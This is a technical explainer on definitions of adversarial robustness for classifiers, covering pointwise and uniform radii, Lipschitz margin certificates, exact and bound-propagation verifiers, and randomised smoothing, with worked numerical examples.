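# Definitions of adversarial robustness: pointwise, uniform and contraction-based stability of classifiers

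## Classifiers, small perturbations and margins

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep its answer when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that image classifiers with very low error rates would mislabel ordinary pictures after changes too slight for a person to see. The literature now contains several precise definitions of robustness that are not equivalent. Some allow each input its own safe distance, some require one distance that works across a whole dataset or every possible input, and some bound how far apart the model's outputs can move. To compare them, we first need to define what a classifier computes and how to measure a change to its input.

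### Inputs, scores and distances

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. F(x) denotes the vector of logits at an input x, and f(x) denotes the predicted label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two logits tie. A perturbation δ added to x can change the predicted label only by moving the input across that boundary.

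The length of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of ℓ∞ length 0.1 but ℓ2 length 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a perturbation of length 1 in both norms, which is larger than the first perturbation in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2.

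The ball of radius ε around an input x contains every input within distance ε of x. The perturbation radius ε is the furthest an adversary may move x. The norm used to measure distance determines the ball's shape, which is round for ℓ2 and a cube for ℓ∞. A claim of robustness means little without both the norm and the radius, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as part of the specification.

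### The first adversarial examples

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the field to two independent discoveries. Biggio and colleagues, working in computer security, showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks at test time, and posed the attack as a minimisation problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

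They started with a correctly labelled picture x and a chosen wrong label, and looked for the ℓ2-shortest δ that made the network give x + δ that label while keeping every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the length of δ and the network's loss on the wrong label, and searched for a weight at which the network gave that label. This method finds a short perturbation but does not guarantee that it is the shortest.

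Szegedy and colleagues found small perturbations that caused misclassification for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. One small MNIST network got 1.64% of test pictures wrong. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (a root mean square, equal to an ℓ2 length of about 1.6) was enough to reduce its accuracy on the training pictures to zero. Random noise was nearly harmless by comparison. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused that network no errors, and 0.3 caused 5%. So the damaging directions are rare, and testing with random noise will mostly miss them. The perturbations also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. When perturbations made for one network were scaled up to a distortion of 0.1, the other network got 43% of the pictures wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

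Small perturbations can change a classifier's output partly because their effects add up across pixels. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If an adversary moves every pixel by ε, choosing each direction so that all the changes push the sum the same way, the sum shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the shift is 3.9, even though each pixel moves by only a twentieth of its range.

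### Which label counts as right

Suppose the adversary moves x to some x′ in the ball. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three different choices in the literature for what to compare the new label f(x′) with. Write c(x) for the true label of x.

| Requirement | Condition on every x′ in the ball | Name of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | f(x′) = f(x) | prediction change |
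| Robustness | f(x′) = c(x) | corrupted instance |
| Error-region robustness | f(x′) = c(x′) | error region |

The terms "stability" and "robustness" follow Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023). *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* defines a classifier as robust at x if it is stable at x and labels x correctly. This is equivalent to the condition in the table because x lies in its own ball. Usage varies, and Brau and colleagues call a classifier "ε-robust" if it is stable, whether or not it labels x correctly.

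Stability alone does not make a classifier useful. A classifier that answers "3" for every picture is stable at every input, in every norm and at every radius, but Calzavara and colleagues dismiss it as useless because it has no predictive power. Training can move a network towards this kind of classifier. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, trained networks to keep their labels unchanged within a radius chosen in advance, and noted that constant functions become the optimal solution when the radius is extremely large.

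The usual remedy is to measure correctness together with stability. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and on which it is stable at radius ε. Certified accuracy is the share of test points that it labels correctly and that have a certificate, a computed proof that no perturbation within ε changes the label. On ten equally common digits, the constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius.

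That still does not determine the true label of x′. This doesn't matter if ε is too small for any perturbation to turn a 3 into a 5, but it does matter at larger radii. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, and altered digits within that radius so that people would read them as different digits. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and on 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was sound, but it guaranteed that the model's label would stay the same even where the true label had changed.

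We can compute the gap in a toy case from Diochnos and colleagues. Inputs are random strings of bits, and the true label is 1 exactly when certain listed bits are all 1. The learned rule has the same form but a different list. Suppose the learned list has 100 bits and the true list has 2. An adversary must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's prediction, since about half of the 100 are 0 in a random string. The rule therefore looks very robust by the prediction-change measure. But it almost always outputs 0, much like a constant classifier, and setting both bits on the true list to 1 makes that output wrong. They prove that the average distance to an error is at most 3 flips.

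They also state that the definitions coincide when the classifier is correct on the original inputs and the true label stays the same throughout the ball. They prefer the error-region definition. A good argument for this choice is that only this definition makes a perfect classifier perfectly robust in every case. Under the stability definition, even a perfect classifier is not perfectly robust if an input lies close to a true boundary between two classes.

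In practice, nobody knows the true label of every point in a ball. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, gives this as the reason for using the corrupted-instance definition, and adds that confusion between definitions has led to claims that only seem to contradict each other. Most formal guarantees therefore guarantee stability. Certified accuracy also requires the prediction at the original input to be correct, and ε is assumed to be small enough that the perturbation doesn't change the true label. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at x, its certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong near x.

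### From a margin to a safe distance

How could anyone prove stability, when a ball contains infinitely many points? The simplest route needs two numbers. The margin m(x) is the highest logit at x minus the second highest. A Lipschitz constant L bounds how fast the logits can move: for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂.

The Lipschitz bound has to apply to the logits because the label changes discontinuously at the decision boundary. A classifier that outputs more than one label therefore has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense.

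Now let y be the predicted class at x and j any rival, and let a and b be the amounts by which a perturbation δ changes their logits. The lead of y over j was at least m(x), and it changes by a − b. For any two numbers, |a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²), with equality when one falls exactly as much as the other rises. And √(a² + b²) cannot exceed the length of the change in the whole logit vector, which is at most L‖δ‖₂. So

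new lead ≥ m(x) − √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂,

which is positive whenever ‖δ‖₂ < m(x) / (√2 · L). No perturbation shorter than that changes the label. With a margin of 3 and L = 3, the safe distance is about 0.71.

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this result in 2018, measuring the margin from the true class instead of the predicted one, so their version also guarantees that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues give the form for other norms. In ℓ∞, with L measured in that norm for both inputs and outputs, the √2 becomes a 2, because the highest score can fall by L times the size of the perturbation while another score rises by the same amount.

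The formula depends only on the ratio of m to L. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes both m and L ten times larger but leaves every prediction unchanged. A small L therefore guarantees nothing unless we also know the margin, even when L is below 1 and the network is a contraction, a map that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor.

Second, the certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. It equals that distance for a linear classifier with two classes whose logits are opposites, F₂(x) = −F₁(x), given the smallest valid L. If the second logit is always zero instead, the certificate is too small by a factor of √2. For deep networks it can be uselessly small, because the Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds ranging from 2.75 to 11 for the eight main layers of AlexNet, a well-known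 image network of the time. Their product is roughly 790,000, without counting the network's normalisation layers. A margin of 10 would then certify an ℓ2 radius of about 0.000009, far less than one brightness step of one pixel in an ordinary digital image. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that small Lipschitz bounds rule out nearby adversarial examples, but large bounds don't show whether any exist.

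### The order of "for all" and "there exists"

Most of the differences between definitions of robustness are in the order of two phrases, "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). For example, "for every lock there exists a key that opens it" allows the key to depend on the lock. "There exists a key that opens every lock" is a much stronger claim, because one key has to open all of them.

In calculus, a function g is continuous if, for every point x and every tolerance η > 0, there exists a distance d > 0 such that moving x by less than d changes g(x) by less than η. The distance d may depend on x. The function is uniformly continuous if, for every η, a single d works for every x. The function g(x) = x² is continuous on the real line but not uniformly continuous. With a tolerance of 1, one may move about 0.05 from x = 10 but only about 0.0005 from x = 1000, and no positive distance is small enough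 for every x.

Put a classifier in place of g and the same two orders appear:

- for every input x in a set there exists a radius ε > 0 within which the label stays f(x);
- there exists a radius ε > 0 such that, for every input x in the set, the label stays f(x) within ε.

The certificate m(x) / (√2 · L) has both a uniform and a pointwise part. The same Lipschitz constant L holds for all inputs, so the logits are uniformly continuous. But the margin m(x) varies from input to input, so the safe distance does too.

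Authors do not reliably use "pointwise" and "uniform" to mark this difference. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, call attacks "pointwise" if they obey one uniform bound at every data point, so both words apply to the same thing. They contrast these attacks with those of an adversary who may move some points further than others. *Concave Certificates* (2026) calls a classifier "(point-wise) robust" when at most a stated share of the data is vulnerable at a single ε. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), "uniform" describes random noise drawn evenly from a sphere. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, avoid both words and write of local robustness at a given input and global robustness at all inputs.

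From here on, "pointwise" means that the radius may differ from one input to the next, and "uniform" means that the same radius applies to every point in a stated dataset. "Global" describes conditions on every pair of nearby inputs in the input space, including regions without data.

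## Pointwise robustness: a separate radius for each input

The term "pointwise robustness" comes from Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They start with a yes-or-no condition. A classifier f is (x, ε)-robust if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

This is a stability condition, since the true label of x does not appear in it. The pointwise radius at x is then

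ρ(x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust }.

The infimum of a set, written "inf", is its smallest member if it has one, and otherwise the value that the members approach from above. For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number and answers "positive" for 0 and above and "negative" for anything lower. At x = 3, the label cannot change when ε = 3, because 0 still counts as positive, but it can change at every larger ε. The set of ε at which the label can change therefore has no smallest member, but its infimum is 3.

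Bastani and colleagues measure distance in ℓ∞, but the definition works in any norm. The definition uses the weaker of the two quantifier orders, "for every x there exists ε > 0", so the radius may depend on the input. In the one-number example, ρ(x) is |x|, which is 3 at x = 3 and 0.001 at x = 0.001. Every input except 0 has a positive radius, but no single positive radius works for all of them.

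### The case for measuring a radius

Bastani and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on any particular attack. Researchers at the time typically generated adversarial examples with a search algorithm, added them to the training data, retrained the network, and tested it with the same algorithm. If the algorithm found fewer adversarial examples, they concluded that the network had become more robust, but it might only have learned to resist that algorithm. The definition of the radius ρ(x) involves the classifier, the input and the norm, but no search algorithm.

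A separate radius for each input also allows for hard cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that an input deep inside a class should have a large radius, while a tiny one may be acceptable near the border between two classes. For example, if a handwritten digit is halfway between a 4 and a 9, the output of any sensible classifier has to change nearby.

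Katz and colleagues count it as a difficulty that someone has to decide what radius is acceptable at each input. Measuring the radius at least avoids guessing it in advance. If a solver can determine whether f is (x, ε)-robust for any given ε, a binary search can find the largest safe value. For example, if f is robust at ε = 0 but not at ε = 20, the next test is at 10, and then at 5 or 15. Ten tests narrow the answer to an interval about 0.02 wide.

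They also propose a condition that suits borderline inputs better. It requires that no class's score change by more than a stated tolerance within a stated distance of x. This can hold right beside a decision boundary, where the label changes. They tested it at five inputs to a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with a perturbation radius of 0.018. Even within this one small network, the scores were considerably more sensitive at some inputs than at others. Three inputs met a tolerance of 0.01, another met 0.02 but not 0.01, and the last met only 0.03, the loosest they tried.

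A radius also applies only to one trained network, not to every network trained the same way. As the title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) indicates, certified robustness can differ greatly between models trained from different random seeds, so anyone who retrains a network has to measure its radii again.

### Robustness as an open neighbourhood

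The definition requires only that some ε > 0 exists, so ε need not be computed. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) examines a version without ε, in which a classification is robust at x if it holds throughout some open set containing x. In Euclidean space, a set is open if every point in it has a ball around it that stays inside the set.

Whether this version holds does not depend on the norm. For an image with 784 pixels, the ℓ2 length of a perturbation is at least its ℓ∞ length and at most 28 times that. Switching between these norms can therefore change a radius by a factor of up to 28, but it can't turn a positive radius into zero. Hornischer counts this as an advantage, since researchers have not agreed on how to measure distance between images.

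Hornischer also explains why the definition may be too weak. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when a network's output, the probability that a picture shows a stop sign, exceeds 0.9. Typical networks are continuous functions, so the pictures that get a "yes" form an open set. Every "yes" is then robust, however badly the network was trained. Requiring a minimum neighbourhood size would rule out uselessly small neighbourhoods, but it would also bring back a single radius for all inputs, which Hornischer rejects on separate grounds.

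Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, keep the definition but change which sets count as open. A person marks the clear examples of each class, and the open sets are the empty set, the whole space, and any set that can be built from the marked sets by intersections and unions. In their example, the classifier labels five images "8" and three images "7", and a person marks three of the 8s as clear. The only open sets are then the empty set, the set of three marked images, and the set of all eight images. The marked 8s are robust, but the other two are not, because the only open set that contains them also contains 7s. The 7s are not robust either, because the only open set that contains them also contains 8s.

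This answers Hornischer's objection, since a continuous network no longer passes automatically. But the result now depends on a person's judgement about which images are clear, and nobody has to check whether a small perturbation of a marked image changes its label. Pichler and Tagliaferri leave for future work the question of how robust a classification is. Determining whether a label stays the same after a change of 1 brightness level or 50 still requires the numerical radius.

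### Frequency, severity and average distance

A test set of 10,000 images has 10,000 radii. Bastani and colleagues summarise them with two statistics, both of which depend on a threshold ε chosen by the evaluator. Adversarial frequency is the probability that an input has a radius of at most ε:

φ(ε) = Pr[ρ(x) ≤ ε].

Adversarial severity is the average radius among those inputs only:

μ(ε) = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ ε].

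A lower number for severity is worse, because it means that the adversarial examples are closer. Neither statistic takes account of true labels.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* uses an older summary, the average distance to the decision boundary over all inputs, with no threshold. It measures distance in the ℓ2 norm and covers binary classifiers. The table compares the three summaries on invented radii, all in the same norm and in units of brightness on a scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 20.

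| Radii of five inputs | Frequency | Severity | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 15, 30, 60 | 3/5 = 60% | (3 + 8 + 15)/3 = 8.7 | 116/5 = 23.2 |
| 3, 8, 25, 30, 60 | 2/5 = 40% | (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5 | 126/5 = 25.2 |
| 3, 8, 15, 30, 120 | 3/5 = 60% | (3 + 8 + 15)/3 = 8.7 | 176/5 = 35.2 |

In the first row, the average distance is above the threshold even though most of the inputs are vulnerable. In the second row, only one input's distance changes, rising from 15 to 25. Frequency improves, but severity gets worse because that input no longer counts towards severity. Severity is therefore safe to compare only between networks with similar frequencies, which is how Bastani and colleagues suggest using it. In the third row, the safest input's distance doubles. This raises the average by half, although the three vulnerable inputs are unchanged.

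The average distance can still distinguish classifiers with equal accuracy. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* gives an example with small square images, each containing one vertical or one horizontal line. It adds a small constant a to every pixel of the vertical-line images and subtracts it from every pixel of the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that sums the pixels classifies every image correctly by detecting this constant, without using the direction of the line. With 25 pixels and a = 0.01, subtracting 0.01 from every pixel of a vertical-line image moves it to the decision boundary, an ℓ2 distance of 0.01 × √25 = 0.05. This distance is the same for every image, so the average is also 0.05. In a four-pixel version of the task, a quadratic classifier also makes no errors, but a perturbation has to alter the line visibly to change the classifier's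 output.

*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) still uses the average, under the name "class stability", to study how many parameters a classifier needs to be both stable and accurate on its training data. The definition of "severity" also varies. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) attributes adversarial severity to Bastani and colleagues but omits the condition ρ(x) ≤ ε, so its version is an average over all inputs. This would change the severity in the first row of the table from 8.7 to 23.2.

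One way around these problems is to report the whole distribution of radii. Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn do this in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, using radii computed by verification software. They found that training on adversarial examples significantly improved the distribution in most cases, on both training and test data. Most of the distributions were not log-normal, so reconstructing them from a mean and a spread would be risky. The computation required for exact verification also limited how precisely they could measure the radii for some of the larger image networks.

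### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from certificates

Measured values of ρ(x) depend on the algorithm used, even though the definition doesn't involve one. Bastani and colleagues considered exact computation intractable and used an approximation. Their networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. If we fix which units pass their input through and which output zero, the whole network becomes a linear function. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ such patterns, and each pattern that occurs has its own region of the input space.

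Their method searches only the region containing x. The logits are linear there, so they can find the nearest input with a chosen rival label by solving a linear program, which computers do quickly. To save time, they try only one rival, the class with the second-highest logit at x.

If the program finds a solution, it is a real adversarial example, and the true radius can't be larger than its distance from x. But the true radius may be smaller, because a closer adversarial example may lie in another region or have another label. Suppose a network with one input and one ReLU favours its first class by

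g(x) = 2 + x − 16 · max(0, x − 1).

At x = 0 the lead is 2. The ReLU outputs zero for all x up to 1, and in that region the lead reaches zero only at x = −2, so the linear program gives a radius of 2. Past x = 1 the ReLU's output is positive and the lead drops steeply, reaching zero at x = 1.2. The true radius is therefore 1.2, and the label is not safe within 2.

The same holds for any attack. Finding an adversarial example at distance r proves that ρ(x) ≤ r, but failing to find one doesn't prove that ρ(x) > r. A certificate gives a lower bound on the radius, as the formula m(x) / (√2 · L) from the previous section does for the ℓ2 norm. If a certificate in some norm covers radius 5 and an attack in the same norm succeeds at distance 18, the true radius is between 5 and 18.

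Pointwise robustness, ρ(x), is defined as the exact distance, and the linear program's estimate is an upper bound on it. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) instead describes pointwise robustness itself as an upper bound.

The gap between the bounds can be wide. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) raised the lower bounds of earlier methods by a factor of up to 3.31. The new bounds hold with at least 99% confidence, which is weaker evidence than a proof, but they suggest that some proven bounds are well below the true radius.

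### What the 2016 experiments found

Bastani and colleagues tested LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, with ε = 20 on the 0–255 scale. They compared their linear program with the search method Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. They also fine-tuned copies of the network, continuing the training with adversarial examples from one of the two methods added to the data. The table gives the results after two rounds.

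| Network | Test accuracy | Frequency by the 2013 search | Frequency by the linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned with the 2013 search | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned with the linear program | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Fine-tuning against the 2013 search cut the frequency by a quarter when measured by that search, but hardly changed it when measured by the linear program. The network had mostly learned to resist one attack, as Bastani and colleagues had warned. They also tried a faster attack that takes a single step of size 20 in a direction based on the network's gradient. It found one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images, compared with roughly 130 for the 2013 search and 715 for the linear program. All three methods estimated the same property of the same network, and even the highest figure is only a lower bound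 on the true frequency.

The evidence for their own fine-tuning is less clear. The frequency fell substantially, from 7.15% to 5.03%, but the linear program both supplied the training examples and measured the result, a practice they had criticised. The frequency fell only from 1.32% to 1.12% when measured by the 2013 search, which is an independent check. Severity measured by the linear program went from 12.4 to 11.7, which is nominally worse. This may be because inputs that become safe drop out of the average, as in the second row of the invented example.

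A larger network did much worse. This 23-layer network, tested on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), had an adversarial frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82, about 1% of the brightness range. Fine-tuning with the linear program lowered the frequency to 59.6% and raised the severity to 3.88, while test accuracy fell from 91.31% to 90.35%. Bastani and colleagues concluded that a significant improvement would need new techniques.

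### How far one radius reaches

The radius at x gives a lower bound on the radius at nearby inputs. If x′ is at a distance t < ρ(x) from x, then the ball of radius ρ(x) − t around x′ lies inside the ball of radius ρ(x) around x, where every input gets the same label. So ρ(x′) is at least ρ(x) − t. For example, if x has a radius of 20, an input 15 away has a radius of at least 5.

An input 25 away has no such guarantee, and its radius could be zero. Two handwritten digits usually differ by nearly the full brightness range in at least one pixel, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 20 around one test image will rarely contain another. Each test image's radius therefore has to be measured separately, and even measuring them all leaves most of the input space unchecked. Katz and colleagues name this as a main drawback of checking robustness one input at a time. They suggest testing random inputs from a distribution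 that represents what the network will receive, but expect this to solve the problem only partly.

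## How robustness at one input is certified

A verifier is a program that tries to produce a certificate for a given input and radius. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it determines whether each claim is true. A program that always returns "unknown" is trivially sound, so the difficulty is in proving true claims in a reasonable time.

### A network with two inputs

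Consider a classifier with two inputs and two ReLUs, which computes the score

s(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

and labels the input "positive" if s > 0 and "negative" otherwise. At x = (1, 1) the score is 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. Suppose an adversary may move x by an ℓ∞ distance of up to 0.5, so that x₁ and x₂ can each take any value between 0.5 and 1.5. Can the label change?

The proof method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which replaces every quantity in the network with a range. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 3, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The first ReLU therefore outputs between 1 and 3, and the second between 0 and 1. The lowest score within these ranges is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. This is negative, so interval arithmetic doesn't certify the point.

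But interval arithmetic hasn't found an adversarial example either. The first ReLU outputs 1 only at (0.5, 0.5), and the second outputs 1 only at (1.5, 0.5), so no single input makes both output 1. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it bounds each ReLU separately, without accounting for the fact that both receive the same x₁ and x₂.

We can settle the question by splitting it into two cases:

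- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero, so s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.5.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂, so s = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is also at least 0.5.

Every allowed input falls under one of the cases, so the true minimum is 0.5 and the label cannot change. Interval arithmetic is sound, because the real outputs always lie inside its ranges, but this example shows that it is not complete.

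### Exact solvers

Exact solvers search through the patterns of which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting zero), since the network is linear within each pattern. Many ReLUs can only be in one state. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so the first ReLU is always on. The solver only has to decide the states of unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can take either sign.

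One approach turns the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input z, output y, and known bounds l < 0 < u on z. The encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z. The constraints describe the ReLU exactly, even if l and u are loose. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) use this encoding to compute exact radii. For each rival class, the solver finds the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation at which the rival's logit matches or exceeds that of the correct class. The smallest of these distances is the pointwise radius ρ(x).

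Another approach uses a satisfiability solver, which treats the on-off states as true-or-false variables. It assumes that an adversarial example exists, fixes some of the states, and checks whether any input in the ball is consistent with them. If none is, the solver records the conflict so that it can skip other combinations containing it. In the example, an adversarial example needs s ≤ 0. If the second ReLU is off, this requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, but the sum is at least 1. If it is on, this requires x₂ ≤ 0.25, but x₂ is at least 0.5. Both states are impossible, so there is no adversarial example.

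These methods require access to the network's weights, and the network must use piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. They work best with the ℓ∞ norm because its ball is a box that linear constraints can describe, while an ℓ2 ball adds a quadratic constraint.

The number of combinations can double with each unstable ReLU. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) note in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* that exact verification is NP-complete in general, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Test problems that Edoardo Manino built for a verification competition illustrate why. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each one encodes a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C". Deciding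 whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause is a standard NP-complete problem.

We can build such a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For the clause "A or not-B or C", the unit ReLU(B − A − C) outputs 1 if A and C are 0 and B is 1, which is the only assignment that breaks the clause. It outputs 0 for the other seven assignments. For each variable x, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 but positive in between, so it penalises fractions. The score is the sum of all these terms. It is zero at any assignment that satisfies the formula and positive everywhere else in the box.

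Take the point with every coordinate at 0.5, and ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞. The label "positive" is robust there exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that was always fast and complete would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too. (Manino's version keeps the clause terms and the fraction penalties as two separate outputs, but the idea is the same.)

This result concerns the worst case, but many large problems are easy. For example, Manino's set has 100 formulas with up to 100 variables each, and four of the competition's tools solved all of them with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per formula.

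### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Interval arithmetic failed on the example because it lost track of which inputs the ReLUs shared. Linear bound propagation keeps track by bounding each ReLU with a linear expression instead of a number. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then ReLU(z) is never above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). For the second ReLU in the example, this gives

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

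Substituting this into the score gives s ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1, which is at least 0 on the allowed inputs. This lower bound is much better than −0.5, but it doesn't quite prove s > 0.

The mixed-integer program gives the same line. With l = −1 and u = 1, its last two constraints are y ≤ a and y ≤ z + 1 − a. Adding them gives 2y ≤ z + 1, whatever value a takes. So we can see linear bound propagation as solving the exact problem without requiring a to be a whole number, which makes the problem much easier but the bound looser.

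The table compares the methods on the example at a general radius ε below 1.

| Method | Lower bound on s | At ε = 0.5 | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.5 − 4ε | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| Linear bounds | 1.5 − 3ε | 0 | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds after splitting | 1.5 − 2ε | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The last row is exact, so the pointwise radius at (1, 1) is 0.75. Interval arithmetic certifies only half that radius, even though this network has only one unstable ReLU.

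Branch and bound combines cheap bounds with case splitting. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the procedure before extending it to pairs of inputs. For a single input, it goes as follows:

1. Compute a bound for the whole ball. If the bound proves that the label can't change, stop.
2. If it doesn't, test the suspected adversarial example by running it through the network. If the label really changes, the claim of robustness is false.
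3. If the label doesn't change, it was a false alarm. Pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem in two, one part where its input is negative and one where it is positive. That ReLU is now linear in each part.
4. Repeat on each part until every part has a proof or one of them contains a real adversarial example.

The bounds have to use the split. In the example, interval arithmetic still gives −0.5 on the half where x₁ ≥ x₂, because it treats the two ReLUs as unrelated. Linear bounds give 2x₂ − 0.5, because x₁ cancels.

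For a ReLU network, the procedure can be made complete, because once every unstable ReLU has a fixed state, a linear program can decide the remaining problem. Which ReLU the verifier splits first strongly affects how many parts it has to check. Fukuda and colleagues describe a common rule, in which the verifier uses the existing bounds to estimate how much each split would tighten the result, then chooses the split with the largest estimate.

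Bound propagation also works for smooth activations such as the sigmoid, since linear expressions can bound them too. But no finite number of splits makes a sigmoid exactly linear, so the completeness argument for ReLUs doesn't apply.

### Randomised smoothing

Exact solvers and bound propagation have to analyse the network's internal calculations. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the network on many inputs, so it works for any architecture, but it certifies a smoothed version of the classifier rather than the original.

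Let f be the original classifier. The smoothed classifier g takes an input x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and outputs the class f is most likely to return. Suppose f returns class y on noisy copies of x with probability p > 0.5. How far can this probability fall if an adversary moves x by δ?

Lee and colleagues answer questions of this kind by finding the worst f among all those with the same p. This f returns y at the points where the likelihood of the noise reaching them from x is highest relative to the likelihood from x + δ, with just enough points included that the noise reaches them from x with probability p. With Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the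 standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ.

Moving x by δ brings it closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖₂, so the probability of y falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This is above one half whenever

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

which is the certified ℓ2 radius. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a probability of 0.99 gives 1.16.

With more than two classes, y can be the most probable class even if its probability is below one half. If no other class has a probability above q at x, then by the same argument none has a probability above Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖₂/σ) at x + δ. Setting this bound equal to the lowest possible probability of y gives a radius of (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With σ = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, this radius is 0.38, compared with 0.13 from the simpler formula.

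Lee and colleagues credit Cohen and colleagues with proving that the Gaussian certificate is tight. In the two-class case, no larger radius follows from p alone, because the f with the flat boundary produces a tie at the certified radius. Certifying a larger radius requires further assumptions about f, and Lee and colleagues obtain such improvements for decision trees. They also derive certificates for adversaries who may change a limited number of coordinates by any amount.

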